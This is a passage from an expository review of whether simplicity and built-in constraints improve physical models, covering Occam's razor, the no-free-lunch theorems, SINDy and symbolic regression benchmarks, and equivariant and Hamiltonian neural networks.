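| −0.01 | 0.0001 | 10,000 |
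| −0.1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| −0.3 | 0.09 | 11 |

Leaving friction out therefore helps as long as the size of the true coefficient is below 1/√n, the typical error of the estimate. So near this threshold, she cannot tell from the data which choice is better. With 100 measurements, for example, a coefficient of 0.1 is no larger than the typical error in estimating it. She needs other information to decide, such as how thick the air is or whether the mass rubs against anything.

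### Equally simple laws that differ in correctness

The researcher could also fix the coefficient in advance at some other value, as the engineer did after calculating it from the properties of the air. Laws with friction coefficients fixed at 0, −0.1 and −0.3 are equally inflexible, and each avoids the estimation error of 1/n. But the wrong values, 0 and −0.3, add errors of 0.01 and 0.04, while the correct value, −0.1, adds none. With 50 measurements, the estimation error is 0.02, so the frictionless law and the correct law are both more accurate than a law with an estimated coefficient, and the law with −0.3 is less accurate.

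In this example, the whole gain comes from reduced flexibility, and how much of it remains depends on how correct the law is. The gain is at most 1/n. The number of components doesn't affect the result, and the law with −0.1 predicts better than the frictionless law at every sample size despite having one more term.

Correctness matters more outside the training range. If the researcher trains a model on these swings and then releases the mass from three times as far, the velocities triple and the squared errors grow ninefold. The break-even point is still 100 measurements. But with 10,000 measurements of the smaller swings, estimating friction adds 0.0009 to the squared error, while leaving it out adds 0.09.

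Most restrictions remove many parameters at once, so a restriction can be partly wrong and still improve predictions. Suppose a researcher has ten candidate terms, all standardised and uncorrelated, and keeps two. With n measurements and unit noise variance, dropping the other eight removes 8/n of expected squared prediction error, because their coefficients no longer have to be estimated. If one of the eight really has a coefficient of 0.1, dropping it adds 0.01, so the restriction improves predictions only when there are fewer than 800 measurements. A better-informed modeller would drop only the seven irrelevant terms, which removes 7/n and adds nothing, and would predict better than the researcher with more than 100 measurements.

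Dubova and colleagues illustrate the same condition with drugs. Assuming that an untested drug has no effect improves predictions if most new drugs do nothing. But aspirin is known to affect the body in several ways, so assuming it has multiple side effects may be more accurate. A wrong simplification can also produce patterns that do not exist. For example, simple models of brain activity sometimes show oscillations when the activity is only drifting slowly.

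### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer developed in the 1990s, are an obstacle to proving that simplicity is the best guess for a modeller who knows nothing about the system.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the idea with a person who eats oatmeal every morning and tries to predict from previous mornings whether it will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction methods. Each method is right every day in one history, makes one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the remaining one. If all eight histories are equally probable, every method is wrong half the time on average, including the one that expects tomorrow to resemble the past and the one that always expects the opposite.

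Under the general theorem, if cases are sorted into two classes and every possible labelling is equally probable, every learning method labels 50 percent of the unseen cases correctly on average. Methods that prefer simple rules therefore do as well on average as methods that prefer complicated ones. Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that, averaged over all possible rules, even their network with a strong preference for simplicity does no better than random guessing.

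Wolpert concluded that anyone who uses a learning algorithm must show that it suits the problems it will be used on. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he still holds that there is no a priori reason to prefer one scientist's hypothesis to another's when the two choose between algorithms differently.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert must justify an average that treats all labellings as equally probable. If they are, then even after a thousand tasty breakfasts the chance that the next one is tasty is still one half. The theorem compares methods in a world where nobody can learn anything, and Wolpert gives no good reason to think that ours is like that. Without this assumption, there is still a weaker result that every method that uses only data fails on some problem where another method succeeds.

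Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that even the weaker result does not undermine most standard methods, because these methods need a model class as well as data. Learning theory provides a guarantee for a procedure that looks for the best-fitting law of the form αx + βv, but not for one that looks for the worst-fitting law, which is a good reason to prefer the first procedure relative to the chosen class.

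This reply justifies the search within a class but not the choice of the class. As Sterkenburg and colleagues note, that choice still depends on what the modeller knows about the domain.

Goldblum and colleagues respond by measuring how far real data sets can be compressed, since random data hardly compress at all. At most about one in 500,000 random strings of bits can be compressed by 20 bits or more. Using neural networks, they compressed the labels of image collections and of tables from many fields by far more than that, and could reject the hypothesis that the labels were random with extremely high confidence. Networks designed for images even did well on tables about subjects such as airline delays, which suggests that very different data sets share some structure.

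The compressibility of real data is a good reason not to expect the average performance in the theorem, but it helps much less with choosing a model, because many competing laws are short. Both −x and −x − 0.1v would compress the researcher's records, so compressibility does not tell her whether the spring has friction. People also tend to collect data where they already suspect a pattern, so the data sets researchers share may be more regular than the world in general.

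### Early tests of the razor

*Exploring the Decision Forest* (Murphy and Pazzani, 1994) tested whether the simplest model that fits the data predicts best. It used decision trees, which classify a case through a series of questions about it. The main example was a rule about five yes-or-no features. A case belongs to the class if X, Y and Z all hold, or if A and B both hold. The smallest tree that expresses this rule has eight questions.

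In each of 100 trials, Murphy and Pazzani picked 20 of the 32 possible cases at random, built every tree that classified all 20 correctly, and tested the trees on the other 12. Trees with five questions made fewer errors on average than trees with four, and trees with seven made fewer than trees with six. From seven questions to sixteen, larger trees made more errors on average.

A tree needs at least eight questions to express the whole rule, so any smaller tree that classified the 31 training cases correctly had to get the 32nd wrong.

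Occam's razor still had some value, since choosing the smallest tree worked better than always choosing one larger by a fixed number of questions. When the true rule depended on only one or two features, the smallest trees were the most accurate. But for the more complicated rule, the best policy depended on the data. When the smallest tree that fitted had six questions, a randomly chosen tree with eight was more accurate 56 percent of the time and equally accurate another 21 percent.

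Murphy and Pazzani suggested that Occam's razor might be a statement about which rules a learner is likely to meet. They still recommended simpler hypotheses for learners who know nothing about the subject, because there are so many complex ones that a learner is unlikely to pick the right one. They thought that learning complex rules reliably requires prior knowledge that favours particular complex hypotheses. Their experiments had at most a few hundred possible cases, and they admitted that their training sets might have been too small for the rules involved.

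In *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor* (1996), Geoffrey Webb added branches to decision trees built by C4.5, a standard program, without changing their performance on the training data. He chose the branches on the assumption that similar cases probably belong to the same class. On average, across a variety of common tasks, the larger trees predicted new cases more accurately. This shows that an assumption about the data can improve predictions more than having fewer branches does. It does not show that complexity itself helps, since the added branches were not random.

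Pedro Domingos reviewed the evidence in 1999 and separated two versions of Occam's razor. He accepted that if two models predict new data equally well, the simpler one is preferable, mainly because people can understand it. He rejected the claim that if two models fit the training data equally well, the simpler one will probably predict better, which he considered false as a universal principle and unreliable as a rule of thumb. To avoid overfitting, he recommended constraints drawn from knowledge of the domain. Physics-based models use such constraints, although their builders often justify them by the version of the razor he rejected.

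The neural networks that Mingard and colleagues later tested fit the same pattern. A strong bias toward simple rules lost its advantage as the true rule became more complex, and the network with this bias usually learned a rule simpler than the true one.

### Where the assumptions come from

If simplicity helps only when the simplifying assumption suits the system, a modeller needs a reason to trust the assumption. Philosophers disagree about whether this reason must come from knowledge of the subject matter or whether simplicity can itself be a reason.

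David Hume argued that every inference from past to future presupposes that nature is uniform, and that nobody can justify this without arguing in a circle. According to Elliott Sober, Hume made a logical error. Every such inference requires some assumption, but it does not follow that they all require the same one, just as every person has a mother but nobody is the mother of everyone. On this view, an appeal to parsimony is only as good as the assumptions specific to its subject. Biologists infer, for example, that the common ancestor of all birds had wings, because otherwise wings would have had to evolve many times. The inference is good if the biological assumption that wings rarely evolve is true.

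John Norton similarly objects that simplicity only stands in for facts about the subject. The spring researcher leaves friction out because air resists motion only slightly. She might say she does so because the resulting law is simpler, but she would include friction if the mass were moving through honey. The break-even calculation is consistent with Norton's view because it does not depend on the length of the equation.

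Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that the local view leads to a regress. The facts about air resistance are also inferred from past observations, and that inference needs further assumptions, and so on without end. The philosopher Samir Okasha finds this regress less troubling than Hume's problem, because the alternative is to rest all inference on one very large assumption that nobody can test. The regress hardly matters to a modeller, who can measure air resistance without solving the problem of induction.

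Eddy Keming Chen (2022) defends the opposite position in *The Simplicity of Physical Laws*, arguing that scientists need simplicity as a basic principle because evidence alone never singles out a law. In the standard theory of electricity and magnetism, for example, charged particles move under the influence of a field. A rival theory could deny that the field exists and instead add a complicated law that lists, for every place and time, the push that the field would have given. No observation could distinguish the two theories, yet physicists would not take the rival seriously. Chen thinks they are right, and that only its complexity counts against it.

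Popper objected that simpler theories are often less probable than complicated ones. For example, a more complicated theory could permit every universe that Einstein's equation for gravity permits, plus a few arbitrary others. This theory cannot be less probable than Einstein's, because it is true whenever Einstein's is. Chen's principle avoids the objection by claiming only that a simpler proposition is more likely to be a law, other things being equal, not that it is more likely to be true. Chen also concedes that simplicity has no precise measure and that the real laws may be less simple than we think. *Laws of Physics* (2023) concludes that Hume's problem of induction reduces to justifying our acceptance of simple laws.

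Chen may be right about fundamental laws, but this doesn't help the spring researcher much. The friction term −0.1v summarises the collisions of the mass with a vast number of air molecules, and is not a fundamental law. The laws with and without friction also make different predictions, so enough data will decide between them. Chen's principle excludes absurdly complicated rivals that no modeller would consider, but it offers little guidance on whether to include one more term.

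The economist Charles Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, knows of no "serious foundation" for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. Simple parts combine into complex wholes, such as molecules into cells, and understanding the parts is not enough to understand the whole. This matters for physics-based models because engineers mostly want to predict wholes, such as a turbulent flow or a cracking beam.

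Manski prefers that scientists report the range of predictions the evidence allows, rather than choose one hypothesis because it is simple. With 100 measurements, the researcher can rule out almost no friction coefficient between 0 and −0.2. After one full swing, the mass could therefore return to anywhere between 53 and 100 percent of its starting distance. A prediction from the frictionless law alone would not show this uncertainty.

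### Are physical laws simple?

Even if simplicity has no general justification, it might still work in physics. Builders of physics-based models often assume it does, and Rowan takes it as "an empirical fact" that the equations governing physical systems are short. Statistical studies of physics formulas are one way to check this.

Constantin, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Patterns in the Equations of Physics*, analysed four collections: 100 formulas from Richard Feynman's lectures, 78 named equations from Wikipedia, 71 proposed formulas for the energy that drove the rapid expansion of the early universe, and 852 formulas from a handbook. They ranked the types of symbol, such as variables, constants, multiplication and the square root, by how often each occurs. In three of the collections, each type occurred about 28 percent less often than the one ranked above it. In the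 early-universe collection, the drop was about 22 percent.

Variables, constants, multiplication and division dominated all four collections. Operations on a single quantity, such as sines and logarithms, made up less than a seventh of the symbols in three collections and at most a fifth in the fourth, compared with about a third in long formulas assembled at random. A program that searches for equations could use this pattern in physics formulas to decide which candidates to try first.

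But the study is weaker evidence that physical laws are short. Constantin and colleagues compared Feynman's formulas with random formulas of the same lengths, so the comparison could not show that real laws are shorter than expected by chance. Formulas average about 11 or 12 symbols in three collections and about 19 in the one about the early universe, where many formulas are speculative. Newton's law of gravitation has eight. The study also leaves out differential equations, which methods such as SINDy look for.

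The pattern might not come from nature either. Physical units must match on both sides of an equation, which favours multiplication and division and restricts functions such as sines to pure numbers. Physicists also reuse familiar forms and invent short names for common expressions. Constantin and colleagues propose a test to separate these influences. A program would evolve formulas only to fit measurements of physical phenomena, and the researchers would check whether the same pattern appears. They report that preliminary experiments support a natural origin for the pattern.

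Physicists may know mostly simple laws because those are the ones they could find and solve. Suppose half of all physical systems obey short laws, and physicists have worked out 90 percent of the short laws but only 10 percent of the long ones. Nine out of ten known laws would then be short, and someone judging from textbooks would greatly overestimate the chance that a new system obeys a short law. Rowan concedes part of this, noting that expediency may play a role because simplified models are easier to work with and can still fit the observations.

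Selection explains why textbooks contain so many short laws, but not why those laws also work in cases that played no part in their discovery. Newton's law of gravitation led astronomers to Neptune, a planet nobody knew about when Newton wrote. Some short laws evidently describe the world accurately over a very wide range. But the evidence is strongest for fundamental laws such as gravitation, and a modeller with a new machine or material usually needs an equation for that particular system.

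For such systems, a short law is often an approximation that holds over a limited range. Nearly any smooth force that pulls an object back to a resting point is close to proportional to the distance from that point at small distances. The law −x may therefore fit a spring well only because the swings are small. The same law describes a pendulum to within 1 percent for angles up to 0.2 radians, so a researcher who measured only such swings would have no reason to suspect a longer formula. At 2 radians, the law gives more than twice the true force.

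## Do equations with few terms predict well beyond their data?

A short formula that fits the data may be the true law, or it may be an approximation that fails outside the measured range. To find out which one a search method finds, researchers generate data from a known law, have the method find a short equation, and test it on motions that were not in the data. Much of this evidence concerns SINDy.

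### How SINDy finds an equation

The method has six steps:

1. Record the state of the system, such as position and velocity, at many moments.
2. Estimate how fast each variable is changing at each moment, usually from the differences between successive readings.
3. Choose a library, which is a list of candidate terms, and calculate the value of every term at every moment.
4. Fit the rates of change with a weighted sum of all the terms, using the coefficients that give the smallest sum of squared errors.
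5. Delete every term whose coefficient is smaller in size than a chosen threshold, and fit the remaining terms again.
6. Repeat step 5 until no more terms drop out.

The deletions are a shortcut, because trying every combination of terms quickly becomes impossible. Mangan, Kutz and colleagues (2017) estimate in *Model selection for dynamical systems via sparse regression and information criteria* that there are about 10³⁸ possible polynomial models for five variables and terms up to the fourth degree.

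Suppose the spring researcher has 10,000 measurements from swings of several sizes, none wider than 1, and uses the library 1, x, v, x², xv, v². Noise gives every term some coefficient, so her first fit might be

acceleration = 0.01 − 0.99x − 0.12v + 0.03x² − 0.02xv − 0.03v².

With a threshold of 0.05, she deletes the constant and the three second-degree terms. Refitting the remaining two gives, say, −1.00x − 0.11v. Both coefficients exceed the threshold in magnitude, so she stops. With a threshold of 0.2, she also deletes the friction term and is left with −x.

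She then releases the mass from x = 3, far outside the range she recorded. By time 20, friction has reduced the real swing from 3 to about 1.1. The law with friction predicts 1.0, because its coefficient is slightly off, while the law without friction still predicts 3.

### When a small coefficient matters

The researcher does not know in advance that the friction coefficient is 0.1, so she cannot know that 0.05 is a good threshold and 0.2 a bad one. With little data, there may be no good threshold. If she had only 200 measurements, each with a typical error of 0.5, noise alone would usually give the term xv a coefficient of about 0.1, as large as the real friction coefficient.

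The result also depends on her units. If she recorded velocity in a unit ten times smaller, her measurements would be ten times larger and the friction coefficient would be 0.01, so even the threshold of 0.05 would delete it.

Champneys and Rogers (2024), in *BINDy*, criticise SINDy for using the size of a coefficient as a measure of its importance. SINDy deletes small coefficients, but a small coefficient can have a large effect. Their example is a small damping term whose omission makes a model unstable when it extrapolates. A modeller cannot tell from the training data how such a term will behave in conditions the data do not cover.

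Rescaling all terms to the same spread removes the dependence on units but can make different terms look alike. Champneys and Rogers compare x² and x⁴ for x between 0 and 1. If the x values are evenly spread, the formula 0.857x² − 0.086 typically misses x⁴ by less than 0.08, so moderate noise hides the difference. At x = 3, the formula gives 7.6, while x⁴ is 81.

Champneys and Rogers conclude that data alone cannot tell a modeller how parsimonious to be. They call parsimony a "cognitive bias" that modellers add to make models easier to interpret and to prevent overfitting. Their method, BINDy, makes this bias explicit by assigning a prior probability to each possible selection of terms. It then draws many equations of different lengths in proportion to their posterior probability. The share of those equations that contain a given term estimates the probability that the term belongs in the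 law, whatever the size of its coefficient. Champneys and Rogers report that BINDy compared well with an established variant of SINDy in three case studies, including one with only 21 points of population data.

### Choosing how many terms to keep

The threshold determines how many terms the equation has, so a modeller can run SINDy with many thresholds and plot the error against the number of terms. The error usually falls steeply as the deleted terms are restored and then levels off. Brunton and colleagues recommend testing the models on held-back data and choosing the one at the bend, or elbow, of this curve.

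In the spring example, the elbow is in the wrong place. For swings of size 1, an equation with no terms has an average squared error of 0.505 in the acceleration. Including −x reduces the error to 0.005, and including friction as well reduces it to zero. The elbow is therefore at the law without friction, which leaves only 1 percent of the variation in acceleration unexplained. A modeller who compared the predicted and actual motion up to time 20 would see at once that a term was missing.

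Mangan and colleagues calculate the whole motion that each of SINDy's candidate equations predicts, measure its error and rank the equations by Akaike's criterion, which also penalises each parameter. They treat equations within 2 points of the best score as strongly supported, and those 10 or more points behind as having no support. This ranking replaces choosing an equation by eye from the bend in the curve of error against number of terms, which is difficult when the bend isn't sharp or several models lie close to it.

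They tested the procedure on the law dx/dt = x − 0.2x³ − 0.1x⁴, using three simulated runs with very little noise. The library contained a constant and the powers of x up to the fifth. These six terms can form 63 equations, few enough to fit them all. The true law had strong support, and the other 62 equations had none. SINDy considered one equation of each length, including the true law. Its one-term and two-term equations kept the terms of the true law with the largest coefficients, but other equations of those lengths fit better. This is further evidence that a term with a larger coefficient is not necessarily more useful for prediction.

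### Tests in which the library contains the law

Brunton and colleagues first demonstrated SINDy on oscillators, the chaotic Lorenz system and the flow of a fluid past an obstacle. They say that in the fluid example, the method found dynamics that had taken experts nearly 30 years to work out. This was impressive in 2015, but the method rediscovered an answer that was already available.

Kaptanoglu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger test in *Benchmarking sparse system identification with low-dimensional chaos*, using 70 chaotic systems with three or four variables. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting point grow until two paths no longer resemble each other, so even the true equations cannot predict an exact path for long. A good model can still reproduce the attractor, the region of states that the system settles into.

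All 70 laws are polynomials of at most fourth degree, and the library contained every term up to that degree, which gives 35 candidates per equation for a system with three variables. Without added noise, most versions of SINDy regularly estimated the coefficients with an error below 1 percent. When the researchers solved the equations from ten new starting points slightly off the attractor, the predicted motion usually settled onto the right attractor.

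They also checked whether long laws were harder to find than short ones, and found almost no relationship. For most algorithms and noise levels, a trend with the law's length explained less than a quarter of the variation in the error. They conclude that the complexity of the equation "factors out" if the library is adequate and the data are good. So SINDy does not seem to succeed on these systems because their laws are especially short. The result better fits Rowan's condition for extrapolation, that the model class must contain the true law and the data must determine its parameters.

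The benchmark slightly overstates the method's accuracy, because the researchers chose the threshold for each system using the test runs. They also point out that an equation with many small wrong terms can predict very well near the attractor. Good predictions there do not show that the equation is correct, and they are little evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

Adding 1 percent noise made the results much worse. With the original version of SINDy, only a few of the 70 equations kept the error in the rates of change below 10 percent. Eight of them produced no motion that stayed within bounds or resembled the real motion. For one algorithm, longer laws also began to have larger errors, although the trend was weak. This would be expected if each extra coefficient adds estimation error.

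Much of the damage comes from estimating rates of change. If the spring researcher records only positions, each with an error of 0.01, at intervals of 0.1, velocities calculated from successive readings are typically off by 0.14, and accelerations calculated from three successive readings by about 2.4, although the true acceleration never exceeds 1. Smoothing helps, but a version of the method called the weak form avoids estimating rates of change from the noisy data. It multiplies the equation by a smooth, bell-shaped function of time and adds up the result over a short window. A standard rule of calculus then lets it use the slope of the bell-shaped function, which is known exactly, instead of the slope of the data. Kaptanoglu and colleagues found that the weak form gave better coefficients even without added noise.

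### Searching without a fixed library

In symbolic regression, the modeller supplies building blocks, such as variables, constants, addition, multiplication and sines, instead of a list of complete terms, and a program combines them into formulas. Most programs imitate evolution. They start with a population of random formulas, change small parts of them, swap pieces between them, adjust the constants and keep the formulas that do well. They usually return the most accurate formula of each size, so the modeller again has to decide how much complexity to accept for a lower error.

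One way to choose between formulas is by description length, the total number of bits needed to write down the formula and the data. For the spring, suppose formulas use an alphabet of eight symbols, so each symbol takes 3 bits. The law without friction, a·x, has three symbols and a·x + b·v has seven, so friction adds 12 bits. Stating the value of b to a useful precision adds about 4 more. With a measurement error of 0.5, including friction shortens the record of the data by only about 0.014 bits per measurement. The law with friction therefore has the shorter total description only after about 1,100 measurements, whereas Akaike's criterion starts to favour it at about 50. Description length is stricter, so it protects better against false terms among the huge number of possible formulas, but it needs far more data to admit a weak real one.

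*AutoSINDY* (Basiri and Nicholson, 2026) describes a program that lists every formula up to a certain size and ranks them by description length. The paper also cites a 2026 benchmark by Brum and colleagues in which the program PySR found the correct form of all nine systems tested, though only two of those systems were also tested with noise.

Basiri and Nicholson's method, AutoSINDy, combines PySR with SINDy. It runs PySR on random portions of the data, splits the resulting formulas into separate terms and removes near-duplicates, keeping the simpler term. SINDy then selects terms from this shorter library using the weak form. Basiri and Nicholson tested AutoSINDy on six simulated systems at eight noise levels, with 20 runs for each combination, or 960 runs per method. They compared it with PySR alone and with SINDy using a wide library of polynomials, sines, cosines and their products,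 which has 50 terms for two variables.

One of the systems was the Van der Pol oscillator, a mass whose friction amplifies small swings and damps large ones. Its equation contains 6 operations, such as additions and multiplications.

| Method | Runs with accurate rates of change on a new motion | Runs whose simulated motion failed | Median operations in the Van der Pol equation |
|---|---|---|---|
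| AutoSINDy | 89.7% | 4.0% | 8 |
| SINDy, wide library | 45.0% | 49.9% | 274 |
| PySR alone | 22.3% | 54.4% | 8 |

In this table, "accurate" means the equation missed less than 1 percent of the variation in the rates of change, and "failed" means the simulated motion was further from the truth than a constant equal to its average.

SINDy's equation with 274 operations often matched the rates of change well, but the motion calculated from it usually went wrong. PySR's equation was as short as AutoSINDy's but never passed the accuracy test for the Van der Pol oscillator. In 116 of 160 runs it left out the term −x, the force that pulls the mass back, which shows that an equation can be short because it lacks an essential term.

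The comparison is somewhat unfair to SINDy because Basiri and Nicholson used one threshold, 0.21, for every system, although users normally adjust it. When they replaced the wide library with polynomials up to the third degree and removed the noise, SINDy found exactly the right terms for the three systems with polynomial laws, including the Van der Pol oscillator. The large equations therefore came from noise combined with a library full of similar terms. Using the weak form with the wide library did not solve this, as only 25.9 percent of those runs were accurate.

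The accuracy test is also lenient enough that the spring law without friction would just pass it, since that law misses slightly less than 1 percent of the variation in acceleration. The simulations lasted only 2 units of time, in which friction would have reduced the spring's swing by only 10 percent. No true coefficient in the six systems was smaller than 0.25, so the tests could not show the risk of the 0.21 threshold deleting a weak term, as it would have deleted the spring's friction.

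One of Basiri and Nicholson's checks supports the argument that restrictions reduce the noise a model fits. They raised the maximum size of PySR's formulas from 8 to 16. Without noise, AutoSINDy's score for identifying the true terms rose slightly from 0.88 to 0.90, where 1 means exactly the right terms. With 5 percent noise, the score fell from 0.81 to 0.70.

### Short laws outside their range

Basiri and Nicholson also tested extrapolation directly, using a pendulum with friction. Its restoring force is proportional to the sine of the angle, and the training data covered angles from −1.88 to 2.70 radians. A variant of AutoSINDy found a three-term law containing the sine, and SINDy fitted polynomials to the same noise-free data. They used both kinds of model to calculate the motion after a release from 2.64 radians, within the range of the data, and from 3.04 radians, nearly upside down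 and outside it. A score of 1 is a perfect prediction.

| Equation | Terms | Score from 2.64 radians | Score from 3.04 radians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine law | 3 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Polynomial, threshold 0.21 | 4 | 0.9831 | Runs away to infinity |
| Polynomial up to degree 5, threshold 0.01 | 5 | 1.0000 | 0.9693 |
| Polynomial up to degree 7, threshold 0.001 | 36 | Runs away to infinity | Runs away to infinity |

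The 36-term equation shows the danger of too many terms, but the four-term polynomial is almost as short as the true law and still fails completely outside the data. This is probably because a cubic fitted to the sine bends down too far. Beyond a certain angle, the fitted force pushes the pendulum outwards instead of back, and it grows with the distance. The five-term polynomial extrapolates much better than the four-term one because it follows the sine more closely.

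In another system from the study, a preference for simple terms often led to the wrong one. The system's friction is proportional to v cos x, where x is the position. For small x the cosine is close to 1, so v and v cos x were almost proportional on the training data, and AutoSINDy kept the simpler v in 118 of 160 runs. Of those 118 equations, 117 still passed the accuracy test on a new motion, but they would fail for large swings. At x = 2 the cosine is negative, so the real friction term adds energy to the motion while the model's term removes it. More data from small swings would not help much, because the two terms differ clearly only in large ones.

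The same study shows that accuracy on new motions depends on which motions the researcher records. The Duffing oscillator has two resting points, and the training data stayed near one of them. When the researchers trained on a part of the recording without the first large swing, no method's median score on a new motion exceeded 0.84. With that swing included, AutoSINDy scored at least 0.97.

### Which laws are short?

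*Ensemble-SINDy* (2022) calls the choice of library "crucial" and recommends starting with low-degree polynomials and adding candidate terms until the equations become both short and accurate. This advice assumes that a short equation can be written with the kind of terms the modeller is adding.

Many laws in chemistry and biology are fractions, which no sum of a few polynomial terms can match. Kaheman, Kutz and Brunton (2020), in *SINDy-PI*, use the example of an enzyme breaking down a substance whose concentration is x:

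dx/dt = 0.6 − 1.5x/(0.3 + x).

Multiplying both sides by 0.3 + x turns this into an equation with few terms,

x·dx/dt = 0.18 − 0.9x − 0.3·dx/dt,

which SINDy can find if the library includes products with the rate of change. The modeller does not know which term to put on the left, so SINDy-PI tries each candidate there in turn. A term that does not belong in the law gives a long and inaccurate equation, while a correct one gives a short and accurate equation. Here shortness serves as evidence that the search has found the right form. In this example, the method tolerated over 100,000 times as much noise as an earlier version for such laws.

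Whether a law is short also depends on the variables. Take a pendulum without friction, in units that make its law for the angle θ simply −sin θ. If a researcher records the sideways distance s = sin θ instead, then for angles below 90 degrees the acceleration of s is

−s·u²/(1 − s²) − s·√(1 − s²),

where u is the rate of change of s. It describes the same motion, but few libraries would contain these terms. Champion and colleagues see no reason to expect sensors to measure the variables in which a law is short. Their method, which learns the variables and the equation together, rewards a network for reconstructing the original measurements, for predicting rates of change in both the old and the new variables, and for keeping the coefficients small. It thus extends the search to variables, but it still assumes that some set of variables makes the law short.

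Unlike a threshold, prior knowledge can exclude terms without the risk of deleting weak ones that matter. Machado and Jones (2023), in *Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics with Side Information (SINDy-SI)*, note that if there are more candidate terms than measurements, infinitely many equations fit equally well, and SINDy may delete terms that matter. They therefore require every equation to obey known facts, such as a symmetry or a population that cannot fall below zero. In the spring example, the mirror symmetry leaves only x and v in the library, so the researcher needs no threshold and cannot accidentally delete friction, however weak it is.

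### Do useful equations need few terms?

Developers of these methods also value short equations because people can interpret them. *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning* reviews how researchers use the word "interpretability" and finds that most equate it with having few terms. Others mean that a reader can see how the equation behaves over a wide range of inputs, or that its terms stand for known physical processes.

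Being able to see how an equation behaves helps with extrapolation even if the equation is wrong. An engineer can work out from the four-term pendulum equation that it predicts an outward push at large angles. If she knows from other sources that a real pendulum does not behave this way, she can avoid using the equation there. She could not easily work out this behaviour from an equation with 274 operations.

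The 2025 review also doubts that a discovery can be both new and interpretable if nobody has the prior knowledge to interpret it. One approach it surveys is to fill the library only with expressions whose physical meaning is already known. For the spring, such a library would contain a friction term because air resists motion. The data would still determine its coefficient, but a small value would no longer be a reason to delete the term.

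## Do built-in symmetries and conservation laws improve prediction?

A neural network has no list of terms to shorten, but a modeller can still restrict it by building in a symmetry.

Suppose the researcher's mass now slides on a table, tied to a peg in the middle by a spring that pulls equally hard whichever direction the mass lies in. If she turns the whole arrangement by 90 degrees, the force turns by 90 degrees too. The force is an equivariant function of the mass's position, meaning that transforming the input transforms the output in the matching way. A function is invariant if transforming the input leaves the output unchanged. The energy stored in the spring is invariant under rotation because it depends only on the mass's distance from the peg.

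An equivariant model applies what it learns from one example to all rotations of that example. If it learns the correct force on a mass one unit east of the peg, it also predicts the correct force one unit north of the peg.

The symmetry also removes candidate functions. A linear law for this spring has four coefficients:

force along x = ax + by,
force along y = cx + dy.

Equivariance requires d = a and c = −b, which leaves two free coefficients, a and b. The coefficient a gives a pull toward the peg, and b gives a sideways force that drives the mass around it. The true value of b is zero, but rotation symmetry alone does not rule out other values.

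### What a correct symmetry is worth

A smaller VC dimension gives a tighter guarantee, but ordinary training might find a nearly symmetric function without help. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, settle the matter for linear models. They compare a least-squares fit with the same fit averaged over all rotations, which makes it equivariant. If the true law has the symmetry and the inputs follow a bell curve that is the same in every direction, averaging lowers the expected squared error on new cases by

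σ² × R / (n − d − 1),

where σ² is the noise variance in each output, R the number of coefficients the symmetry removes, n the number of measurements and d the number of inputs. The formula holds when n is larger than d + 1. With fewer measurements than inputs, averaging can help even without noise.

For the spring on the table, R and d are both 2. If each force reading has a typical error of 0.5, the gain with 20 measurements is 0.029, which is half the error from estimating four coefficients. With 200 measurements, the gain is only 0.0025.

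As with a fixed friction coefficient, a wrong constraint can add more error than it removes. Imposing d = −a and c = b instead also leaves two coefficients and removes just as much estimation error, but no such law can describe a pull toward the peg from every side. The best one predicts no force, which adds an error of 2 if x and y each have variance 1.

### Networks that learn an energy function

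Conservation of energy is a different kind of restriction. A Hamiltonian neural network, which Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019) introduced in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, takes a position q and a momentum p (mass times velocity) and outputs a single number H, which plays the part of the energy. A fixed rule from nineteenth-century mechanics then gives the motion:

rate of change of q = slope of H with respect to p,
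rate of change of p = −slope of H with respect to q.

For a frictionless spring with a mass and spring constant of 1, H = ½q² + ½p². Hamilton's equations then give the correct motion, in which q changes at the rate p and p at the rate −q. They keep H constant because the change in H due to q cancels the change due to p. Training adjusts the network until the rates of change computed from its H match the measured ones.

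Greydanus and colleagues compared this network with an ordinary one that predicts the two rates of change directly. Both had three layers with 200 hidden units. Trained on 25 noisy recordings of a simulated spring, each with 30 readings, the two fitted individual readings about equally well. Over long calculated motions, the ordinary network drifted to higher or lower energies, while the Hamiltonian network stayed close to the true energy. The difference was larger for two bodies orbiting each other, where the Hamiltonian network's error on single readings was about ten times lower and its energy error was lower by several orders of magnitude.

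Greydanus and colleagues also used readings from a real pendulum, which slowly lost energy to friction. The Hamiltonian network kept the energy roughly constant anyway. They called this a fundamental limitation of the design.

### Is energy conservation the reason?

Hamiltonian networks differ from ordinary ones in several ways, so their success does not show which differences matter. In *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) separated the effects of these differences using simulated pendulums and springs that conserve energy exactly. They tested each model on motions 20 times longer than those it trained on.

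Energy conservation explained little. Models with larger errors in the predicted motion also had larger errors in the true energy, and a Hamiltonian network had about the same energy error as an ordinary network with the same motion error. A Hamiltonian network conserves the energy function it has learned, which need not be the true one. Suppose it learns H = 0.55q² + ½p² for the spring. The predicted motion conserves H exactly, but if it starts at rest at q = 1, the true energy rises from 0.50 to 0.55 and falls back twice in every cycle. *The energetics of force errors in machine-learned molecular dynamics* (2026) makes a similar point about simulations of atoms, where the reference energy can change even though the model conserves its own.

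Gruver and colleagues next trained ordinary networks with a penalty for departing from Hamiltonian structure. Even the best penalty strength improved predictions only negligibly, and for larger systems, the networks closest to that structure often predicted worse. A penalty encourages the structure without guaranteeing it, so this test is weaker than one that builds in only that structure.

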